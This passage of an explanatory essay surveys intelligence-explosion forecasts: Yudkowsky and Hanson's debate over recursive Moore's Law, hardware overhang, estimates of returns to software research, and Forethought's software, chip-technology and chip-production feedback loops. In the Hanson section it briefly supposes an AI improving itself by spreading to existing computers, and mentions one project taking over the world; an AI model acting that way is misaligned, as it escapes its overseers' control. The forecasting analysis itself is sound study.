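The argument also assumes that everything the researchers do speeds up along with their thinking. Suppose instead that 6 of the 18 months go to physical waiting, such as making and testing trial chips, and that this wait never shortens. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and approach 6. Progress ends up exponential again, three times as fast as before, with no singularity.

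| Months taken by | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 1, with 6 months' fixed waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 12 |
| Third | 4.5 | 10.1 | 18 | 9 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 7.6 | 18 | 7.5 |
| Fifth | 1.1 | 5.7 | 18 | 6.8 |
| First ten together (about 1,000-fold) | 36 | 68 | 180 | 84 |
| All doublings together | 36 | 72 | no limit | no limit |

Whether the equation has a singularity matters less than how quickly the first several doublings happen. There is a singularity with k at 1.5 and none with fixed waiting, but researchers in the two cases reach a thousandfold improvement only 16 months apart. In both cases, they get there in far less than the 15 years it would take at the old pace. Even with k at 1.5 and six months of waiting, a thousandfold improvement would take about nine years.

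It is harder to say how much of the work would not speed up. Yudkowsky acknowledged that instruments and machinery have generally improved more slowly than computers. Astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by telescope time, whereas mathematicians need little besides thought. He argued that most fields are closer to mathematics, since most laboratories shut down overnight so that researchers can sleep, which would make no sense if equipment were the bottleneck. Telescopes and particle accelerators, by contrast, run around the clock on tight schedules.

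But the overnight shutdown only shows what limits researchers who think at human speed. If they thought a hundred times as fast, equipment could easily become the bottleneck in the same laboratories. Yudkowsky expected that investment would then shift toward faster equipment, which nobody has had much reason to build while human thinking is the slower step. He also accepted that building equipment takes much longer than rewriting a program, and compared the delay to the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction's growth in the Chicago reactor. Chip factories are an obvious source of such delay because they take years to build.

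### Could rising difficulty cancel the speedup?

Yudkowsky replied to Kurzweil that there was no reason for chips to get harder to improve at exactly the rate that would preserve the old trend. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if they suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI took over the research, and that if the difficulty had been rising that steeply all along, human engineers could never have achieved exponential progress.

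This last step holds only for a fixed amount of research, and the chip industry kept adding researchers. If it had doubled its research effort each time computing power doubled, it would have produced a perfectly steady Moore's Law with k at 2, without needing a coincidence. AI researchers who only became faster in step with the chips would then continue that trend. Yudkowsky's case therefore depends on how fast research effort grew. He noted that Intel's investment took longer to double than computing power did, which would put k below 2 if investment is a fair measure of research.

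He also suggested that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to meet the schedule the industry expected. Moore's Law would then look smooth even if the difficulty of improving chips varied irregularly, and extrapolating it would be a poor way to predict what faster researchers could do.

Counting researchers may also exaggerate k. Some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, so doubling a laboratory's staff usually less than doubles its rate of progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers to produce new generations of chips twice as fast. Researchers who think twice as fast avoid this problem because they speed up the whole sequence of discoveries. An industry that had to double its staff for the next improvement may therefore have needed less than twice as much sequential thinking, and faster minds could accelerate progress where extra copies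 would not.

A different objection is that the engineers behind Moore's Law never worked at a constant speed. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, argues that Yudkowsky overlooked cultural evolution. Engineers' genes may have stayed the same over the past century, but their education, software, computers and networks all improved, so Moore's Law came from a partnership of people and machines that kept getting better. On this view, an intelligence explosion has been under way for a long time, and machines' share of the work will gradually rise.

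Yudkowsky had answered an earlier form of this objection with a thought experiment in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 using either computers from 1998 or sealed computers from 2018 whose design they could not study. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 or 17, respectively, because computing power was not what limited the engineers. But if the engineers themselves ran on the chips, chips from six doublings in the future would speed up everything they did 64-fold. A commenter who had worked at Intel disagreed about the human engineers. He thought chip design time would shrink almost in proportion to computing power, though much of the physical experimentation behind new manufacturing processes would not go any faster.

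The objection is a valid correction to the series 18, 9, 4.5. If better tools were making engineers more productive all along, each doubling required more effective research than the one before, and k was above 1. But k would have to be at least 2 to prevent an acceleration, and neither the blog post nor the former Intel engineer gave a reason to think it was that high.

### The Lucas critique and the outside view

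Yudkowsky described the wider disagreement as being about which kinds of trend to trust. His own argument drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to keep inflation moderate, economists had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. When the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the higher inflation, and the relationship changed. Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of people's behavior, which are more likely to stay the same.

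The critique as applied to chips is that Moore's Law describes what human engineers achieved per calendar year, and AI researchers would change one of the causes of that progress. Yudkowsky illustrated this with minds running a million times as fast as people. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking a person could do between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in under 21 hours. It would be odd to predict that they'd still need 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

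The example is a convincing argument against assuming that chip progress would keep to a fixed calendar schedule, but it does not establish how much faster progress would be. If six months of each doubling were spent waiting for physical processes, researchers who thought a million times faster would still need at least six months per doubling.

Hanson defended what psychologists call the outside view, which means predicting an outcome from the record of similar cases. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Hanson thought the same was true of predictions about the far future. Theorists can easily invent quantities such as "difficulty" and "optimization power" that nobody has measured, and he wanted them to show that such concepts gave useful insight into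 familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

His own reference class was the few events that permanently raised the growth rate of everything on Earth: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, in that order. In 2008 he concluded from their timing that another such change could well come within a century, and that the economy would then double every one to four weeks or so.

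Yudkowsky objected that people who take the outside view rarely agree on what to compare the future with. Kurzweil chose the history of computing, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true. People with rival causal models can at least look for evidence about the causes, but there is no obvious way to settle a disagreement over comparisons. Yudkowsky also thought Hanson's numbers were more precise than the evidence allowed. Hanson's numbers did vary a good deal. In an earlier paper, he had cited a median projection from historical growth in which the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without any such change, although he had attached large uncertainties to it.

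Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error. He claimed only that faster researchers would make chips improve faster, and did not estimate by how much.

Causal models can sometimes meet Hanson's demand for evidence from familiar cases. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* describes a group of models in which new ideas raise output, higher output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. These models fit the long acceleration of the world economy reasonably well and explain why it stopped. From about 1880, people had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output no longer led to more people, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI that could replace human researchers might restore the feedback from output to new ideas. The growth trend changed when one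 of its causes did, which supports Yudkowsky's general point but doesn't show how difficult chips are to improve.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson had been skeptical of the speed-up argument since Yudkowsky first presented it on the Extropians mailing list in 1996 under the name "recursive Moore's Law". In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, Hanson (1996) objected briefly that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed argument that computing power would double every two subjective years.

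He gave a fuller answer after Moravec published his equations. Anyone can write down equations that do or do not have singularities, Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, pointed out, and the ones to take seriously are those that best explain the growth that has already happened. In the usual approach, economists multiply many factors together:

dY/dt = F₁^a₁ × F₂^a₂ × F₃^a₃ × …

Y is output, and the factors include machinery, technology, population and education. Each exponent is below 1, so increasing one factor alone brings diminishing returns. But if the exponents of all the factors that grow with the economy add up to more than 1, increasing those factors together brings increasing returns. For Hanson, the important question was whether AI would raise that total from below 1 to above 1, and he did not rule that out.

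The slow growth of the rest of the economy is a strong point in Hanson's favor. His *Is a singularity just around the corner?* notes that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Over the last few centuries, population doubled every 70 years and consumption per person every 35, which together imply an economy that doubles about every 23 years. Rapid progress in computers did not make everything else grow at a similar rate. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a collection of posts mostly from 2008, Hanson observed that dozens of factors usually speed each other up at the same time, and that the result is nearly always exponential growth. A model that includes only two of these factors and omits everything else, including diminishing returns, can easily suggest growth to infinity. A real explosion would need a feedback loop much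 stronger than all the effects holding it back.

Hanson still expected AI to have enormous effects. He thought the first human-level AIs might be "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains, which anyone with enough hardware could copy. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what happens to a standard growth model when computers can do human jobs. He assumed that 1 percent more labor raises output by 0.25 percent, 1 percent more ordinary capital by 0.5 percent, and 1 percent more computers by 0.02 percent. Technology in general improves by 1 percent a year, the human population grows by 1.5 percent, and the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. Before machines can replace people, the economy's annual growth rate in percent is

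(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3.

The division reflects the fact that a larger economy can afford more capital and computers, which make it larger still. When machines can do all human work, labor becomes something people can buy at the falling price of computers, and its weight of 0.25 moves over to them:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45.

The economy had been doubling every 16 years and now doubles every 18 months. Growth is ten times as fast, even though minds are no smarter or faster and chip progress has not sped up.

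From Yudkowsky's point of view, the flaw in Hanson's model is that computer prices keep halving every two years no matter how many researchers the economy can copy, as they do on Kurzweil's chart. Hanson also tried a variation without this assumption, in which technology improves with the economy's cumulative output and computers get cheaper as people build more of them. In that variation, when machines take over only 4 percent of labor's contribution to output, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate keeps rising. Hanson went back to fixed rates of progress for the rest of the paper because he wanted conservative estimates and did not want readers to suspect that his dramatic results came from some peculiarity of the model.

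Hanson's model also accelerates without limit when production feeds back into technology, so the two men differed less over the equations than over how much confidence such a model deserves. Yudkowsky added that Hanson's model of ems understated the effects of AI, since owners of computing power could use it for faster minds, or for larger and better-designed ones, and not only for more copies. Hanson replied that every model has to leave some factors out, and that omitting a factor does not mean considering it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that these particular omissions all made the estimate too low.

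Hanson said people should watch for a transition sometime in the next century, lasting several years, to economic growth a hundred to a thousand times faster. But he found it implausible that one AI project could, within weeks, get so far ahead of everyone else that it could take over the world.

The argument started with a question Yudkowsky used to ask people when he was seventeen: what would happen to Moore's Law once computers were doing the research? By 2013 he had also lost interest in that question, and he doubted that Moore's Law would play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He thought an AI trying to become more capable would probably improve its own algorithms and spread to existing computers long before it was worth waiting for Intel's next generation of chips.

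## The view that better software alone is enough, on chips that already exist

Some researchers think decades of hardware growth have already supplied enough computing power to run a very large number of automated AI researchers. They think these automated researchers could set off an intelligence explosion within months by finding software that does more with each chip.

### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist by the time anyone develops the software. The computers' owners could switch them to AI at once, so the first powerful system would soon be one of many.

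Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, arrived at the idea by questioning the hardware-based forecasts of Moravec and Solomonoff and asking what would follow if software were the harder part. Sandberg (2010), summarizing their talk in *Why early singularities are softer*, noted that computing power had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He suggested that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to do in sequence. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not match 1,000 people working for ten.

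The size of the overhang depends on how late the software is. If researchers develop it as soon as the largest computers can run it, the first human-level AI will take up nearly all the computing power its developers can afford. That will leave little for more copies, and the explosion will at first grow only as fast as the hardware does. If the software takes longer, hardware will keep improving in the meantime. With price-performance doubling every 1.7 years, a ten-year delay would let developers run about 60 copies on the budget that would once have paid for one, and a twenty-year delay would let them run about 3,500.

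People who are optimistic about software should therefore expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, and pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and gradual. He also mentioned slowing Moore's Law as a precaution, though he doubted anyone would want to.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, made the same argument starting from Moore's Law. If computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for general intelligence stay out of reach, the AI population could quickly exceed the human population once someone finds them, and each AI might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, fitted this into a more general equation:

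rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary, Bostrom thought hardware might have low recalcitrance, meaning it would be easy to improve, because a project could grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another of the group's summaries, he concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad on balance. It would create a bigger hardware overhang, with more computing power already available when the necessary software arrived. That would leave people less time to respond and give small projects, which he expected to be less careful about safety, a better chance of reaching superintelligence first.

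### Whether developers have already used up the overhang

An obvious objection is that AI developers no longer leave much hardware idle. Well before the current boom, a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that if hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, it would be surprising for a project to reach human-level AI without having used a lot of hardware on the way. Developers have since behaved much as the commenter expected, ordering chips years ahead and using nearly all the computing power they can get. Epoch AI found in 2026 that they don't yet control most of the world's AI chips, but *Taboo compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, argues that the relevant quantities are how much hardware a lab is using and how much it could use if it wanted to, not the global supply.

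Some people have taken this as a reason to develop AI quickly. If the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's chips, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of such systems, and society has time to adapt. The online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the grounds that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, but it produced a species that could do very different things. A steady increase in computing power might likewise have sudden effects.

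Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) argued that if something like a language model reaches human-level performance, the hardware that trained it will be able to run millions of copies at once. Even a developer with every chip in use can therefore have an overhang when training ends.

### How many researchers one cluster could run

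The number of copies follows from the size of the training run, the time it takes and the cost of running one copy. Suppose that:

- training takes 10^28 operations;
- the training run lasts four months, or about 10^7 seconds;
- a copy that matches a human expert needs as much computing power as a human brain.

The figure for training comes from Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They also put a human's learning up to the age of 30 at 10^24 operations, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, so the brain would do about 10^15 operations per second. This falls between the estimates of Moravec and Kurzweil. The cluster does 10^28 / 10^7 = 10^21 operations per second, so it can run

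10^21 / 10^15 = 1 million researchers

at human speed, or about 33,000 researchers who each think 30 times as fast as a person. If the chips reach 40 percent of their rated speed, the cluster needs about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a fifth of all the AI computing power that was running at the end of 2025.

The third assumption is the weakest. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson point out that the first AI to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of thinking to produce what an expert produces in one second. The million researchers in the example would then do the work of a thousand people at most. Recovering that factor of a thousand would take ten doublings of efficiency, or five years at the six-month doubling time that Eth and Davidson estimate for recent software. They expect much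 faster progress once AI is doing the research, but an overhang that takes a year or two to appear is less alarming than one that exists on the first day.

A calculation based on the size of the model gives a similar answer, and shows why the overhang grows as models do. A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running the model takes 2. If developers train a model with N parameters on 20N tokens, training takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. Running one copy at ten tokens per second takes 20N operations per second. A cluster that completes the training in T seconds can therefore run

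(120N² / T) / 20N = 6N / T copies.

The formula gives 600,000 copies for a model with a trillion parameters and a four-month training run. Eth and Davidson likewise estimated that a frontier training cluster in 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies. The true number is probably lower, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models. But a hundred times as much training computation would support about ten times as many copies, so the overhang grows even if developers keep every chip in use.

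An overhang happens only once, however large it is. A million new researchers would speed up software research when they started work, but progress would slow again if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the number of researchers.

### Estimating returns to software research

Eth and Davidson use the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware once AI does all AI research. This happens only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Dividing the past growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r, even though humans have done nearly all the research so far.

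On large problems, the typical class of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient per year over several decades, while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general of about 4. Eth and Davidson give this estimate little weight because most people with those jobs and degrees were not working on better algorithms.

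They rely more on estimates that Epoch AI made for particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data needed | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula) | 3.5 |

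Chess falls below the threshold of 1, and linear programming is barely above it. Image recognition has the best data and is the closest of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate also uses the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort, so it is off if the average researcher's productivity changed over the period.

Image recognition is also very different from AI that does research. Eth and Davidson thought r for AI software as a whole was probably between 1 and 4, and lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. Davidson and Houlden considered each adjustment separately.

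| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: efficiency of training image recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training, for example by teaching them to reason | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
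| By 2030, software will be closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Some of these steps have evidence behind them, but others are little more than guesses. The first doubles r because small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying it by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. The reduction from 3 to 1.7 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, but OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

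The final figure is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in both directions nearly cancel. The upward ones multiply r by almost 3, and the downward ones divide it by a little more than 3. Accepting only the upward adjustments could give an r of 4, and accepting only the downward ones could give 0.4. As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimated r from the cost of running AI, ignoring any gain in capability, and got between 1 and 2.

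They chose a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the central estimate of 1.2 and spread probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 58 percent of the range lies above 1, so their forecast of about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate follows directly from this choice. The 60 percent figure is better read as "slightly more likely than not" than as a measurement.

Progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software doubles in the first month after AI takes over research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in ten months before the slowdown becomes severe. If r is 3, those four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Both calculations assume that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done.

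### How much progress would fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden dropped that assumption when they estimated the size of a software explosion. In their model,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p is the number of times the pace of research doubles if the amount of AI labor doubles overnight. They put p at about 0.3, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work, and because experiments need computing power as well as labor. With r at 1.2, each doubling then takes about 97 percent as long as the one before. This is acceleration, but it is gentle.

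The model lowers r steadily as software approaches the best that is physically possible, where r reaches zero. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to that limit, measured in doublings, and progress slows from then on.

Much of the speed in the median case comes from the initial speedup when AI takes over research. Davidson and Houlden supposed that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would replace every human researcher at an AI company. In their economic model, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it another 5.5 times as fast, for a total of about 15. Answers from five AI researchers in a survey implied a speedup of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewer phrased the question. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8,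 with a range from 2 to 32.

They assumed that software had recently accounted for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. Eight years of software progress in one year would then amount to four years of overall progress, even if the pace never rose above its initial level.

The distance to the limit is harder to estimate. If AI needs 10^28 operations to learn what a person learns with 10^24, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. Davidson and Houlden also argued that the brain itself is far from optimal. It has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 seconds of experience, whereas a language model with that many parameters would train on about two million times as much data. They concluded that software could improve by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of overall progress at recent rates. The low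 end of that range is 10,000 times the hundredfold gain over three years for GPT-2, which they cited as about the largest improvement in training efficiency that anyone has measured.

Combining all these ranges, Davidson and Houlden forecast a chance of about 60 percent that an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress at least ten. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40 and 10 percent. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. They thought 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a completely different approach to AI.

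Eth and Davidson argued that months-long training runs need not rule out progress this fast, because developers could use part of each improvement to shorten them. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, developers could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added this to the model, the results hardly changed. Letting AI speed up research gradually beforehand, starting from the systems of 2025, had a larger effect, raising the chance of ten years of progress in one to about 30 percent. This was probably because that version also started with a higher r and more room for improvement.

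Davidson and Houlden describe their forecast as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. It assumes that computing power stops growing when AI takes over the research, which makes it conservative if companies keep buying chips. It also assumes that nobody slows the research to check that it is safe.

### How fast software is improving

All estimates of r for AI depend on how quickly software has been improving, and researchers disagree widely about this. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* collects the main estimates for language models. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that software efficiency rose threefold each year. In 2025, Scher estimated a twentyfold yearly gain. The essay's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

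The difference between 3-fold and 10-fold progress a year could decide whether r is above 1. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, using the higher figure multiplies it by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1, if the estimate of research effort stays the same. An r of 0.7 would become about 1.5, and the forecast would change from a slowdown to an explosion.

The estimates vary so much because data are scarce. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. One method is to compare models of similar ability and measure how quickly the training computation falls, but a single pair of models can give absurd results. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used about a fifth of the training computation. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, in a year. Other researchers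 fit a statistical model to many systems. Ho and colleagues did this but assumed that every company had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this false assumption could have made their estimate as much as nine times too high.

Some software gains grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a small training run of 10^15 operations, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. In a run 30 times larger, it was 26 times as efficient. Extended to 10^23 operations, the trend implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold, with most of it coming from two innovations, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

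If this is right, much of the apparently steady software progress came from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs. That progress would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing, however many AI researchers were looking for new ideas, and estimates of r that credit it to research effort are too high. Davidson and Houlden's reduction of r from 3 to 1.7 allows for a similar effect, though perhaps not all of it. But the largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates the trend five orders of magnitude beyond them.

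Better training data may explain much of the rest, and would be less of an obstacle to a software explosion. Developers now filter their data heavily and use existing models to write more of it. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training computation. AI researchers could keep improving data on the same chips, although a model can't get far beyond the one it learns from by imitation.

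The essay concludes that a software explosion is less likely than its author used to think, but still possible. It puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold improvement in software within a year at about 15 percent. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, that would be five years of progress, and their model puts the chance somewhere between 20 and 60 percent.

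## The view that an explosion would run through chip design and chip factories

If software research alone weren't enough to cause an intelligence explosion, AI could still cause one by designing better chips and eventually building them. More and better chips would run more AI systems that do research, which would speed up work on both software and hardware. This explosion would probably start later and more gradually than one that needed only software. The case for it also depends more on Moore's Law, because the chip industry's record is the main evidence that hardware research produces better chips.

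### Three loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe three ways in which AI could feed back into its own progress:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and anything else that gets more out of the same chips.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Existing factories can then produce better chips.
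- In the chip production loop, robots also do all the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories, so the number of chips can grow without human labor.

Proponents of this view expect AI to take over AI research first, then chip research, then chip production. An AI company can record how its own researchers work, train AI on those records and test most results on a computer. Chip research involves more varied tasks and experiments that need physical equipment, and its specialists often pass on their skills in person, at companies that do not develop AI. Chip production requires advanced robots, and robotics has progressed more slowly than other areas of AI.

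The delays are shortest for software, longer for new chip technology, and longest for new factories. Training a new model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one is faster. Factories must first adopt a new chip technology, and then need many months to produce a useful number of chips. Building new factories takes years.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above |
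|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Many months | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years | 80% | 90% |

These percentages are very rough. They assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere. The software figure is a little below Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 60 percent. For chip technology, Forethought relies on the historical record, in which computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research. It then adjusts for this research having used equipment as well as thought, and for chips now being closer to their limits.

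The high figure for chip production depends much less on historical data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chips, so returns start at about 1, and any improvement in robot design takes them above 1. Scarcer raw materials would lower returns, but better ways of finding and using materials have in the past more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought considers three paths plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology together cannot sustain an acceleration, so progress continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as robots build more factories. In the bumpy one, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows until the hardware loops are strong enough to speed it up again. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make chips and factories much faster,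 so the hardware loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

The path an explosion took would also affect who controls AI. A software explosion could happen inside a single American company. If it also needed better chips, it would depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needed many more factories, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would play a larger role.

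### Why the loops strengthen each other

The returns to software and chip research add up because both kinds of research increase the number of AI researchers that a fixed budget can run. That number is proportional to S × H, where S is the efficiency of software and H is the computing power that a dollar buys. If AI does all the research on both and the number of researchers rises by 1 percent, software eventually improves by rS percent and hardware by rH percent, where rS and rH are the returns to research in each, so the number of researchers rises by another rS + rH percent. If that sum is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

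Even with rS at 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, the two together would accelerate as long as rH was above 0.6.

Adding the strengths also lets us check Forethought's percentages. Two loops together sustain an acceleration whenever either could do so alone, and sometimes when neither could. If the chances for software and chip technology were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed alone would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35, or about 83 percent. For all three loops, it would be about 97 percent. Forethought's figures of 75 and 90 percent are lower, which makes sense only if the loops tend to succeed or fail together. That seems reasonable, since AI researchers could be less useful than expected in every field at once.

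### A condition for explosive growth

The paper by Davidson and colleagues on networks of technologies extends this reasoning to an economy in which AI does only some of the work. It covers four sectors: the production of ordinary goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and research on all other technology (A). In each sector, f is the share of tasks that AI has taken over from people. Growth becomes explosive if

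fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1.

Each term measures how much further the number of AI workers would rise, after an initial 1 percent increase, because of their work in that sector.

- **fY** is the effect of producing more goods. One percent more AI workers raise output by fY percent, once businesses have expanded their buildings and machinery to match. If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, they buy fY percent more of them.
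- **fS·rS** is the effect of better software. Research effort rises by fS percent, because AI does only that share of the tasks. Software efficiency then rises by fS × rS percent, and the same chips can run that many more AI workers.
- **fH·rH** is the effect of better hardware, which works the same way. Each dollar buys more computing power, so the number of AI workers rises even if nobody spends more on chips.
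- **fA·rA/(1−α)** is the effect of better technology in general, which raises output and so pays for more chips. Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1−α is the share that goes to workers. The division reflects the fact that a more productive economy also builds more machinery, which raises output again.

Like k in Yudkowsky's reactor, the sum has a threshold of 1, above which each increase in the number of AI workers leads to a larger one.

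Davidson and colleagues estimated the returns from past research. They put rS at 1 and rH at 5, the latter by comparing Moore's Law with the growth of research on chips. The last term, rA/(1−α), is about 0.53. If workers receive 60 percent of income, rA is only about 0.32, so research outside computing faces much steeper diminishing returns. The software value, rS, matches the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that software efficiency and the inputs to AI research have both tripled each year.

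### How much rests on Moore's Law

These returns imply surprisingly low thresholds. If AI takes over only hardware research tasks, the condition is 5fH > 1, so it has to do 20 percent of them. If it does the same share of hardware and software research, the condition is (1 + 5)f > 1, and the threshold is 17 percent. If it does the same share of tasks everywhere,

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.53) > 1,

and the threshold is 1/7.53, or 13 percent.

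Hardware research supplies about two-thirds of the feedback (5 of the 7.53), though it employs a tiny part of the workforce. The thresholds therefore depend heavily on the estimate of rH.

| Value of rH | AI does hardware research tasks only | Same share of hardware and software research | Same share of tasks everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 13% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 28% |

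Under the model's other assumptions, partial automation could still meet the condition without the favorable record of chips, but the threshold would be higher. If rH is half the historical estimate, the threshold for the whole economy rises from 13 to 20 percent, and if hardware research is no more productive than software research, it rises to 28 percent. If hardware research contributed nothing, the other three sectors would be enough at about 40 percent automation.

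Crossing a threshold would not necessarily lead to a sudden explosion. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth could take many decades to become explosive if the sum were only slightly above 1. Growth could also be unusually fast without being explosive. In their model, automating 8 percent of tasks across the economy is enough to double its long-run growth rate.

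Software research may already be past these percentages at some companies. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was doing 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. If fS were 26 percent for the whole field, the software term would be 0.26, and the condition would hold once AI did about 11 percent of the tasks in each of the other sectors.

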